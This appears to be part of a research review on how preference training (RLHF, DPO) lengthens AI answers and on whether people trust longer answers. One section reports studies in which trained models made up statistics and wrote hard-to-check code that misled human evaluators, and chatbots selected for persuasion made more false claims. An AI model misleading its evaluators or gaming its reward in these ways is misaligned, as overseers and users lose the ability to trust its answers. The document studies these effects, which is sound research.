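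The study was small, though. The 33.7% matches 30 of the 89 pairs left after the researchers removed ties and three-way splits, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Judging by the published agreement score, all three raters agreed on only about one pair in six, less than the one in four expected from picking between the two answers at random. The option to call a tie explains some of this, but many raters probably had no strong preference.

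The longer versions also differed in wording and content. In the paper's example, "reduces stress" became "notable reductions in cortisol levels associated with stress", and the long version added a recommendation to exercise for 30 minutes a day. Raters may have been objecting to stiff prose. The instructions also required raters to pay close attention and give a detailed reason for each choice, so they were probably less likely to go by length than someone hurrying through hundreds of pairs.

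Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at ordinary preference data and found that when only one of two answers was formatted as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. If answers with lists also tend to be longer, some of the apparent preference for length is a preference for layout.

Other work confirms that people sometimes prefer simpler or shorter answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites studies in which people preferred simple explanations of simple events and direct answers to straightforward questions. *BiasReducer* (2026) collected votes from Chatbot Arena in which people chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Because the researchers kept only such votes, the collection can't show how common they are.

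Padding therefore helped the peer reviews and seems to have hurt the AI answers. One likely explanation is that Goldberg and colleagues showed evaluators one version at a time, while Bharadwaj and colleagues showed both. Someone who sees only a padded text has to guess whether a shorter one would have said as much, but seeing both makes the repetition easier to notice. Expectations about length also differ, since authors expect several hundred words from a reviewer, but few people expect that many in reply to a one-sentence question. Showing the same padded answers singly to some raters and in pairs to others would help separate these explanations.

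If comparing answers side by side helps raters notice padding, raters in preference training have some protection against it that users reading a single answer lack. Training could still lengthen answers if raters usually prefer the longer ones for their content. But users who came to trust long answers would not necessarily choose the longer of two when asked to compare them, so their trust might not feed back into training.

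### A sign of competence or just useful

When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it listed excessive wordiness among the model's limitations. It blamed over-optimisation, which means training too hard on an imperfect reward, and bias in the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". OpenAI had the data and was admitting a fault in its own product, so the statement deserves some weight. But OpenAI gave no figures and didn't say whether the longer answers really were more comprehensive.

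The claim about a loop depends on raters choosing longer answers because they take length as a sign of competence, rather than because they want the added content, such as the advice on wrapping. None of the studies described here asked raters which of these reasons they had.

The closest evidence is in the criteria that Goldberg and colleagues used. Padding raised the score for coverage most, and coverage is closer to usefulness. It raised the score for showing an adequate understanding of the paper least, and that criterion is nearly a question about the reviewer's competence. The evaluators seem to have thought mainly that the padded reviews dealt with more, and only to a smaller extent that their writers knew more. Their misplaced confidence was therefore mostly in how complete the reviews were, rather than in whether they were right.

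*Make The Most of Prior Data* (2022) cites a 2017 suggestion that people prefer longer summaries because they find them more readable, clear and informative. This explanation, which is not a measured result, also attributes the preference to usefulness.

The raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues explained every choice in writing. Those explanations could help show whether they chose longer answers for their length, but the paper doesn't analyse them. Verbosity scores are less useful. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), another dataset of human choices, raters judge an answer's length against what the prompt requires, and they give the top verbosity score to both repetitive and richly detailed answers.

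Researchers could directly test whether raters choose longer answers for their length by showing them padded and unpadded versions of the same answer and asking which they prefer and how likely each is to be right. Raters who prefer the padded version and also think it more likely to be right are taking length as a sign of competence, while those who prefer it but think both equally likely to be right have some other reason, such as finding it more useful.

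## Training runs in which length explained most of the reward gain

Raters choose the longer of two answers only somewhat more often than the shorter one. Training on these choices could lengthen answers slightly or a lot. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models on three collections of preferences, and the average answer grew by 27%, 59% and 130%. In the collection with human raters, nearly all of the rise in reward came with the extra length.

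### Three collections of preferences

Singhal and colleagues ran RLHF on each collection, starting each run from an instruction-following version of Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was then the standard algorithm for the last stage.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Open questions with long answers | Technical questions from StackExchange | Conversations with an assistant |
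| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Upvotes on the website | Generated automatically |
| Pairs of answers | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Longer answer preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |

Only the WebGPT preferences came from raters in the usual sense. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them under an instruction such as to be unhelpful, and the other counted as preferred without anyone choosing between them. If length correlates with preference in that dataset, the cause is how the model writes when instructed to give good or bad answers.

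One WebGPT question was why adults don't roll out of bed. Before training, the model gave one sentence about muscle memory. After training, it wrote seven sentences, adding that moving in one's sleep is uncomfortable, that falling could cause injury, and that some medical conditions make people move more at night. It concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort, which doesn't fit well with its opening point about muscle control.

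### Comparing answers of the same length

If a reward model favours length, a language model can raise its average score just by writing more. To separate this effect from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, in bands of 20 tokens, and compared scores before and after training within each band. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

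Suppose short answers score 1.0 on average before training and 1.1 after it, while long answers score 2.0 and 2.1. If nine answers in ten are short before training and nine in ten are long afterwards, the average score rises from 1.1 to 2.0. Answers of a given length improved by 0.1, which is about 11% of the 0.9 gain. The rest comes from writing long answers more often.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
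|---|---|---|---|
| Total rise in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Same share, with three times the penalty for leaving the starting model | 15% | 57% | 19% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers after ordinary training were as short as the starting model's, so the comparison within groups of similar length rests on the few lengths that both models produced. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the run with triple the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which made the lengths overlap more. The share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for about 85% of the gain.

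Stack looks better partly because its answers had little room to grow. Singhal and colleagues cut answers off at about 256 tokens, and the starting model's answers already averaged 203. They also suggest that technical questions may give a reward model more to judge by than length.

This method, like Stiennon and colleagues' comparison of summaries at equal length, counts any useful content that comes with extra length as an effect of length. The figures therefore show that the models raised their scores mainly by giving longer answers, but not that the extra text was padding.

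### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues next discarded the reward model and rewarded only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

An answer at the target length scores 1, and one at half the target scores 0.5, regardless of content. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. OpenAI models of the time, prompted to act as raters, compared the trained model with the starting model on 500 questions per collection.

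| How often the new answers beat the starting model's (average tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Reward for length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Reward for length alone, no penalty for leaving the starting model | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

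Training on length alone did about as well as training on a reward model fitted to thousands of preferences. This casts doubt on the reward models, and perhaps on the simulated raters, since LLM judges may favour length themselves. But the judges did not simply pick the longer answer. On WebGPT, the longest of eight ordinary answers averaged 141 tokens and won less than half the time, while the model trained for length won 56% of the time with answers averaging only 118 tokens.

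Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model explains the difference. Rambling or repetitive text is improbable under the starting model, so a model that must write more while staying close to it may do best by adding description. The run without the penalty supports this on WebGPT and RLCD, where answers were even longer but won less often. If they are right, training for length can improve answers as a side effect, at least as judged by an LLM.

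None of these comparisons measured whether the answers were true. A longer answer can reach the right conclusion and still explain it wrongly, as in one example from WebGPT. The question was which mixture a strong magnet would separate. The starting model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups, in five words. After ordinary RLHF, the model gave a longer answer that correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails but attributed the separation to a magnetic force between the two metals. The magnet actually attracts the iron and leaves the aluminium behind.

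### How a weak tendency in the data becomes a strong one in the score

To find out which part of RLHF made answers longer, Singhal and colleagues first changed the last stage. They tripled the penalty for diverging from the starting model, reduced the reward for longer answers, discarded very long answers during training, and rescaled the reward. On WebGPT, the changes that worked cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. The length penalty and the discarding of long answers each failed on two of the three datasets because the reward stopped rising. In every successful run, answers were still longer than before training, and length accounted for a similar share of the reward gain.

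Changing the optimisation did not change its target, so the researchers examined the reward models. When these models scored eight answers to the same question, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The correlation was strongest on WebGPT even though its data favoured length the least, with the longer answer preferred in 55.7% of comparisons.

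Even a weak preference for longer answers among raters can produce reward scores that correlate almost perfectly with length. Suppose a reward model could detect only an answer's length, and raters chose the longer answer in 56% of pairs. The reward model could do no better than to score longer answers slightly higher. The gaps between scores would be small, but length would account for all of them. A language model trained on those scores could improve them only by writing more.

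The WebGPT reward model was partway to this extreme. It agreed with raters on 61.5% of pairs it had not seen in training, not much better than always choosing the longer answer. To see why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers over several passes through the training data. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little about what made one answer better. When it scored one answer much higher than the other, that answer was usually the longer one, whether or not raters had preferred it. The model seems to have learned to reward length from a minority of easy pairs and then done so for all pairs.

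Balancing the data tests this explanation, and it also comes close to the test described earlier for a bias passed on once. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until preferred answers were longer by a given amount as often as they were shorter by that amount. The results differed widely:

- On Stack, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the 203 it started with, and the simulated raters preferred them to those from ordinary training 57% of the time.
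- On RLCD, the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62. Answers grew to 82 tokens instead of 94.
- On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's agreement with raters fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, and the researchers report no successful training run with it.

Stack therefore gives good evidence that an imbalance in people's preferences passed into the model, though those people were website voters, not raters. On WebGPT, the only collection that used raters, the reward model had almost no signal left once length was removed. RLCD shows that a balanced collection can still produce a reward model that favours length.

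Singhal and colleagues tried a different change, adding pairs in which the rejected answer was a good answer to some other question, so length alone could not explain why it was worse. This lowered the correlation between length and reward in all three collections, to between 0.35 and 0.43, without making the reward models less accurate. Answers still grew in every collection, and on RLCD they reached 112 tokens, longer than with ordinary training.

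Answers also grew longer with DPO, which does not use a separate reward model. They went from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than the original one with 7 billion. Answers did not grow, however, when the reward model was fitted to judgements of harmlessness. That model gave longer answers slightly lower scores (a correlation of about −0.3), which makes sense because a short refusal is often harmless.

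### How much one round can lengthen answers

Because the ideal policy weights each answer by e^(r/β), we can calculate how far a small reward for length shifts the average answer.

Suppose the lengths of the starting model's answers to a prompt roughly follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², and the reward rises by b for each extra token. Suppose also that whatever else affects the reward is unrelated to length. The probability of an answer of length L is then proportional to:

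before training: e^(−(L − m)² / 2s²)

after training: e^(−(L − m)² / 2s²) × e^(bL/β)

Adding the exponents and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance but a different mean:

new mean = m + b·s²/β

With invented values of s = 60 tokens, b = 0.002 and β = 0.05, the shift is 0.002 × 3,600 / 0.05 = 144 tokens. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward of 0.002 per token means that raters would choose an answer 60 tokens longer than another only 53% of the time. A single round of training amplifies this slight preference so much that the average answer becomes longer than about 99% of those the starting model would have written.

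The shift is proportional to the variance in length as well as to the reward per token. If s were 30 tokens instead of 60, the shift would be only 36 tokens, because training can only reweight answers that the starting model might give. We should therefore expect the largest growth on open questions, where a model may write two sentences or two pages. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that when optimisation is weak, a behaviour shifts by approximately its covariance with the reward under the starting model, divided by β as defined here. For length that covariance is b·s², and if length is normally distributed and the reward per token is constant, the result is exact however strong the optimisation.

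The runs by Singhal and colleagues provide a rough test of the formula, under which tripling β should cut the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT, growth fell from 130 tokens to 20, below the predicted 43 or so. On Stack it fell only from 54 to 47, though the cap on length may have hidden part of the difference, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. So the formula shows how a small preference can have a large effect, but it doesn't reliably predict how much answers will grow. PPO may stop well short of the ideal policy, and with a real reward model, the 500th token won't add as much reward as the 50th.

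The correlation between reward and length is an even worse guide to how much answers will grow, because it doesn't account for β or for how much scores and lengths vary. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the relationship as strong, but reports correlations of only 0.18 to 0.39 across three models. The model with the weakest correlation had the largest increase in average answer length, from 513 to 689.

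### Newer reward models can penalise length

Since 2023, developers have tried to remove the preference for length from the data they use to fit reward models, and some may have gone too far. *One Bias After Another* describes a test on school mathematics problems, where it is easy to lengthen a solution while keeping its answer correct. The researchers had a language model solve each problem many times, then picked a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one of similar length (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation, bringing its average length to 477 words.

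They gave these solutions to five reward models and counted how often each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. A reward model that ignored length would do equally well with both versions of the correct solution.

| Reward model | Correct solution at ordinary length | Correct solution padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
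| Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, built on Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Allen AI, built on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. Its 83.7% score on padded solutions therefore almost entirely reflects a preference for length, and it would presumably have favoured padded wrong solutions too, although the test did not include any. The four newer models were much better at recognising correct solutions but did worse when those solutions were padded. They still ranked the padded solution above the wrong one more than half the time.

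Giving a padded solution a lower score is reasonable, since few people want 477 words on a school problem, but ranking a correct solution below an incorrect one because of padding is harder to defend. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes or clumsy explanations, so length may not be the only cause of the drop in score.

The newer models also showed much weaker correlations between length and score on ordinary chat prompts. Across 64 answers to the same prompt, the average correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.13 for the four newer models and was 0.17 for the older one. The corresponding correlations from Singhal and colleagues were 0.55 to 0.72, though with different prompts and answers. Pooling answers to different prompts raised the newer models' correlations to between 0.27 and 0.47. But pooled figures can mislead, because some questions need long answers and RLHF reweights the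 possible answers to one prompt at a time.

Training with newer reward models can still lengthen answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on chat prompts, using the Skywork reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Although this is one of the reward models that penalised padded mathematics, the larger Qwen3 model's average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

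These results are compatible. Of the four newer reward models, this one had the highest correlation with length on chat prompts, at 0.13, and by the formula, a small reward for length can have a large effect when answers vary widely in length. The reward model may also give lower scores to padded worked solutions but higher scores to chat answers that cover more. Either way, testing a reward model on fixed pairs of answers is not enough to predict how a language model trained with it will behave.

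The longer answers did score better on the benchmark, at 90.6 compared with 77.2. But when Li and colleagues scaled the reward down for answers longer than others to the same prompt, the model reached 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so almost none of the extra length was necessary for the improvement. Ordinary training sometimes harmed the smaller model. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

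Training can also lengthen the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, even when no rater's preference for length affects the reward. On mathematics and programming tasks, for example, developers can use a program to check the result and reward the model for being correct. Li and colleagues attribute the longer reasoning to inefficiency, because models write much more of it for a slightly better chance of being right. In one of their runs, the average solution to a set of mathematics problems grew from 3,994 tokens to 5,006 with accuracy unchanged at 92.1%, although the average length fell on a harder set. Many assistants hide this reasoning or show only a summary, and users cannot gain confidence from the apparent thoroughness of text they never see. Longer reasoning is therefore not evidence that preference training is lengthening the answers people read.

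## Training that raised approval of wrong answers

Preference training can make answers longer and also make people more likely to accept wrong ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check models' answers from before and after training. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted many more of the wrong answers afterward.

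### Checking answers against the clock

In the question-answering task, each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read all of it.

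In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for its problem, an average of 34.

Wen and colleagues trained small models with PPO, using three rewards. For the questions, one reward model imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and another imitated votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate the students, who in a pilot study had typically tried two or three simple tests per program.

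| | Questions (reward from judged arguments) | Questions (reward from Chatbot Arena) | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

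The last two rows cover only questions and problems that the model got wrong both times, so the rise can't come from a change in which ones it got wrong. In the first column, evaluators of the trained model made mistakes more than half the time.

The changes in approvals and mistakes also show how many of the extra approvals went to wrong answers, because each newly approved wrong answer adds a mistake and each newly approved right answer removes one. For every 100 programs, approvals rose by 14.3 and mistakes by 14.4, so if accuracy did not change, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, about eight of the nine extra approvals went to wrong answers. With the other question-answering reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 per 100, while approvals of right answers fell by about 5.

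People became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones after Wen and colleagues' models were trained, whereas longer explanations in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues left that ability about the same. If Wen and colleagues' models had learned only to write more, we would expect people to approve more of the right answers too.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain it either. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and approval of wrong answers rose much less.

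The evidence on how sure people felt is weaker. Evaluators gave their confidence in steps of 25%, and after the model was trained they more often said they were 100% sure of a wrong answer to a question. For programs, their confidence shifted mainly towards 75%. A correct judgement of a program earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a mistake earned $1 or $2, so claiming to be certain always earned the most on average. Wen and colleagues warn against reading these confidence labels as probabilities.

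### Better arguments for the same mistakes

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. It might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or offer a quotation unrelated to its choice. After training, it kept to one answer and invented or selected evidence that evaluators found convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

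The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read. Evaluators instead relied on three to five tests that they wrote themselves, and the programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure let the evaluator find the error.

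Wen and colleagues don't report whether answers grew longer, and their printed examples are mixed. The trained model's argument with the invented statistics runs to about 170 words before the excerpt breaks off, compared with about 105 for the untrained model's. But in an example about journals that are partly free to read, the trained model's argument is shorter. It gives neat but false reasoning and leaves out the quotations that might have exposed the mistake.

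These examples also bear on the commitment hypothesis of Steyvers and colleagues, that a model writes whatever fits the answer it has already given. Wen and colleagues' models stated their choice first both before and after training, but the untrained one sometimes contradicted itself. Committing to an answer first was not enough to make the argument consistent, at least in a model this small, and training seems to have added the consistency.

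### A replication that reversed one result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering models had hardly any chance to learn the right answers. During training, the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o compared the cut passages with the originals and judged that 86 to 89% of them no longer had enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could favour arguments that sounded right but could not check them against the text.

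When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model had learned to argue for a guess, choosing the same letter for about 98% of questions. They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer Llama model that could read it, asked for the reasoning before the answer, and changed the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

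In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that cutting text is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. This defence is only partly convincing, because a reward model without the passage can't check any quotations, whereas even a hurried rater can look one up, as the evaluators could. The original paper also presented its training as standard and did not mention these restrictions.

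The human results stand despite the critique. People with the passage in front of them approved more wrong answers after training. The experiment shows what can happen when a reward cannot distinguish a right answer from a plausible one, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

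Their own evidence is limited too. They repeated only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward and did not recruit new evaluators. The repaired model still got 28% of questions wrong, and its arguments for those wrong answers may have been more convincing than before. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect there. The programming result is therefore the stronger one, and also the one where length is least likely to have persuaded people.

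### Chatbots selected for persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on political persuasion with far more people, almost 77,000 British adults. They measured how much participants agreed with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared people whom a language model had tried to persuade in conversation with people who had no such conversation.

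To make the chatbots more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This method didn't change the chatbot's weights, but like RLHF, it favours replies that the reward model scores highly.

With two open Llama models, selecting replies this way increased persuasion by 2.32 points, added 1.15 checkable factual claims per conversation, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points and did not significantly increase persuasion.

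OpenAI's own training may have had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two releases of GPT-4o that they took to be the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI doesn't disclose what it changed, so attributing this to preference training would be a guess.

Prompts produced the largest changes in the number of claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 release to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy more plausibly fell because a chatbot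 that has to keep producing facts runs short of true ones.

People moved further towards a position after hearing a case for it that contained more false statements. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. These changes of opinion do not directly measure misplaced confidence, because political opinions have no right answer and participants did not say whether they believed each claim.

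The reward also differs from the one in preference training, where a rater might mark down a one-sided argument. This reward model predicted only whether a reply would change someone's mind.

### More claims and more words

An answer with more claims will usually be longer, because each claim takes words to state. But an answer can also get longer without making new claims. In the 150-word answer about thawed meat, the line on ice crystals adds a claim, but the closing sentence only repeats the yes. A chatbot could also make more claims in a message of the same length by replacing an anecdote with three statistics.

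Hackenburg and colleagues call their measure "information density", but it counts claims per conversation, not per word. It rises when a chatbot writes more in the same style or fits more claims into the same number of words. The measure therefore can't separate a preference for information from a preference for length.

The number of claims also appears to explain only a small part of the training effect. Across the eight instructions compared, each additional claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the 1.15 claims added by the reward model would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rate may not carry over exactly, since the instructions differed in much besides the number of claims. The reward model probably also selected for other qualities, such as better arguments or a more suitable tone, and possibly for length.

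### Cutting the trained model's answers back

The first check on Wen and colleagues' results would be to compare the word counts of the model's arguments before and after training. If the arguments didn't get longer, length can't explain why people approved more of them.

If the model's arguments are longer after training, researchers could cut each one to its former length and show it to new readers. They would use questions on which the model chose the same answer before and after training, so that only the argument differed. Each reader would see one version of the argument per question: the original from before training, the full one from after training, or the shortened one. Suppose readers accept 45% of wrong answers with the original arguments and 65% with the full arguments from after training. If they accept 60% with the shortened arguments, length accounts for at most 5 of the 20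 points. If they accept 47%, the increase depends almost entirely on the removed text.

The researchers can test the effect of length itself by deleting repetition, but deleting a fabricated statistic also removes a reason to believe the answer. They would therefore need two equally short versions of each answer, one without the filler and one without some of the evidence. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of answers designed to separate content from verbosity and use them to train reward models. Similar pairs could work here if people checked that the rewriting had not made the answers sound more or less certain.

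Under the three-minute limit, a longer argument also leaves readers less time to check the passage, so it could raise approval of wrong answers even among readers who don't trust longer arguments more. Giving half the readers unlimited time would help distinguish this effect from a length bias.

The study should also include right answers, because a length bias should raise approval of both right and wrong ones. It would also have to be much larger than the original, in which Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions in total for each task. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 65%, researchers would need about 1,500 independent judgements of wrong answers for each version.

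## Whether the effect grows over repeated rounds of training

When each round of training starts from the previous round's model, answers can keep getting longer without any change in raters' taste, as the earlier example of a fixed preference showed. The growth can also speed up.

### What the growth would look like

According to the one-round formula, training adds b·s²/β tokens to the average answer, where b is the reward for each extra token, s is the spread of answer lengths, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the values used earlier, this comes to 144 tokens. If the first model's answers average 200 tokens, the first round brings them to 344. The change in later rounds depends mainly on b.

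If raters' taste stays the same, so does b, and every round adds another 144 tokens. If raters like longer answers only up to a point, say 600 tokens, b shrinks as the average approaches that point and growth dies away. And if reading long answers makes people value length more, b grows along with the answers. The third row below assumes that b rises in proportion to the average length, which makes answers 72% longer each round. (To keep the arithmetic simple, b changes only between rounds.)

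| Average length in tokens | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for length stays the same | 200 | 344 | 488 | 632 |
| Preference fades to nothing at 600 tokens | 200 | 344 | 436 | 495 |
| Preference strengthens with exposure | 200 | 344 | 592 | 1,018 |
| Preference stays the same, but lengths spread out | 200 | 344 | 770 | 2,905 |

Only a preference for long answers that strengthens with exposure matches the strong form of the claim. All four rows are the same in the first round, so comparing a model before and after one round of training can't distinguish them.

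The last row shows that fast growth doesn't prove there is a loop. The increase depends on the square of the spread, and longer answers probably vary more in length. If the spread stays at 30% of the average and raters' preference doesn't change, answers still grow faster than they do when the preference strengthens.

How much a strengthening preference can lengthen answers also depends on which model each round starts from. Suppose every round starts from the original model, whose answers average 200 tokens, and fits it to raters' current preference. A fixed preference then gives 344 tokens every time. A strengthening one gives 344, 448 and 522 tokens in the first three rounds and levels off at about 714. The loop still reinforces itself, but each token added to the average answer strengthens the preference enough to add only 0.72 tokens in the following round, so the increases keep shrinking.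 If each added token led to more than one further token, length would grow without limit even though every round started from the original model.

### Faster growth from a judge that never changed

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model for three rounds with the same judge, and the growth in answer length sped up. The judge was Starling-RM-34B, a reward model fitted to rankings by GPT-4. In each round, the judge compared pairs of answers, DPO trained the language model on the results, and the trained model became the starting point for the next round.

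The original model's answers to AlpacaEval's 805 questions averaged 1,376 characters. The average rose to 2,058 after the first round of training and about 5,600 after the third. The first round added about 680 characters, and the next two added an average of about 1,770 each. The judge was a fixed program and no person took part, so a change in taste could not have caused the growth.

A growing spread of lengths may not be the whole explanation, because the rounds differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues used existing answers from a public dataset in the first round and the model's own answers afterwards, and they chose β separately for each round. When they added a length penalty from the second round on, answers averaged 2,045 characters after three rounds, and the model did better in comparisons that adjusted for length.

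They describe the longest answers as full of meaningless repetition and overly complex reasoning. One of their examples is a numbered list explaining why people can see the moon during the day. Its first item, that a full moon is almost as luminous as the sun, is false, and so is its fourth, that the moon is always in the sky during the day. A short answer would have had less room for such errors.

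### Models that judge their own answers

A fixed reward model can't be part of a loop, but a model that judges its own answers could be, because training may change its judgement as well as its writing. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built from Meta's Llama 2 70B. The model was first fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,775 examples of grading. It then wrote four answers to each of several thousand new prompts and graded them itself out of five. The best and worst answers to a prompt formed a pair for DPO, and the trained model repeated the process.

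GPT-4 compared the answers at each stage with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| | Average length (characters) | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 1,092 | 9.94% |
| After one round of self-judged training | 1,552 | 15.38% |
| After two rounds | 2,552 | 20.44% |

Answers grew by 460 characters in the first round and 1,000 in the second. The win rate rose by about five points each time, so the gain per added character was less than half as large in the second round. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the rising win rate, since GPT-4 may favour longer answers.

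This could be a small example of the loop, with the model learning to write longer answers and then favouring length more when it grades. But Yuan and colleagues don't report how strongly the model favoured length as a judge at each stage. The faster growth in the second round might also be due to its larger training set, which had 6,942 pairs of answers compared with 3,964 in the first. At least some of the change in the judge was an improvement, because its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Having all three versions of the model grade the same long and short answers would show whether its preference for length also grew.

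No human reader took part in these rounds. People wrote the initial examples, and the researchers checked some of the results, but nobody's confidence in an answer affected what the model learned next.

In a follow-up paper, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added a control on length, warning that choosing pairs purely by score leads to a "length explosion". They used the shortest of the answers that scored close to the best as the preferred answer, and the longest of those that scored close to the worst as the rejected one. Over four rounds with a version of Llama 3, average length stayed between 1,949 and 2,064 characters. The model's win rate adjusted for length still reached 39.4%, compared with 22.9% for the original Llama 3 model.

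"Explosion" is a strong word for the growth in their own runs. When they switched the control off for the fourth round, the average rose from 2,064 characters to 2,212, or about 7%. They also ran the earlier self-judging method for comparison, and in its first three rounds, when they chose pairs by score alone, answers averaged 1,983, 1,940 and 1,967 characters. Other choices may have held length down in those rounds, since they discarded pairs with very long preferred answers in at least the first one and selected which version of each trained model to keep. Even so, a model that judges itself doesn't always end up writing much longer answers.

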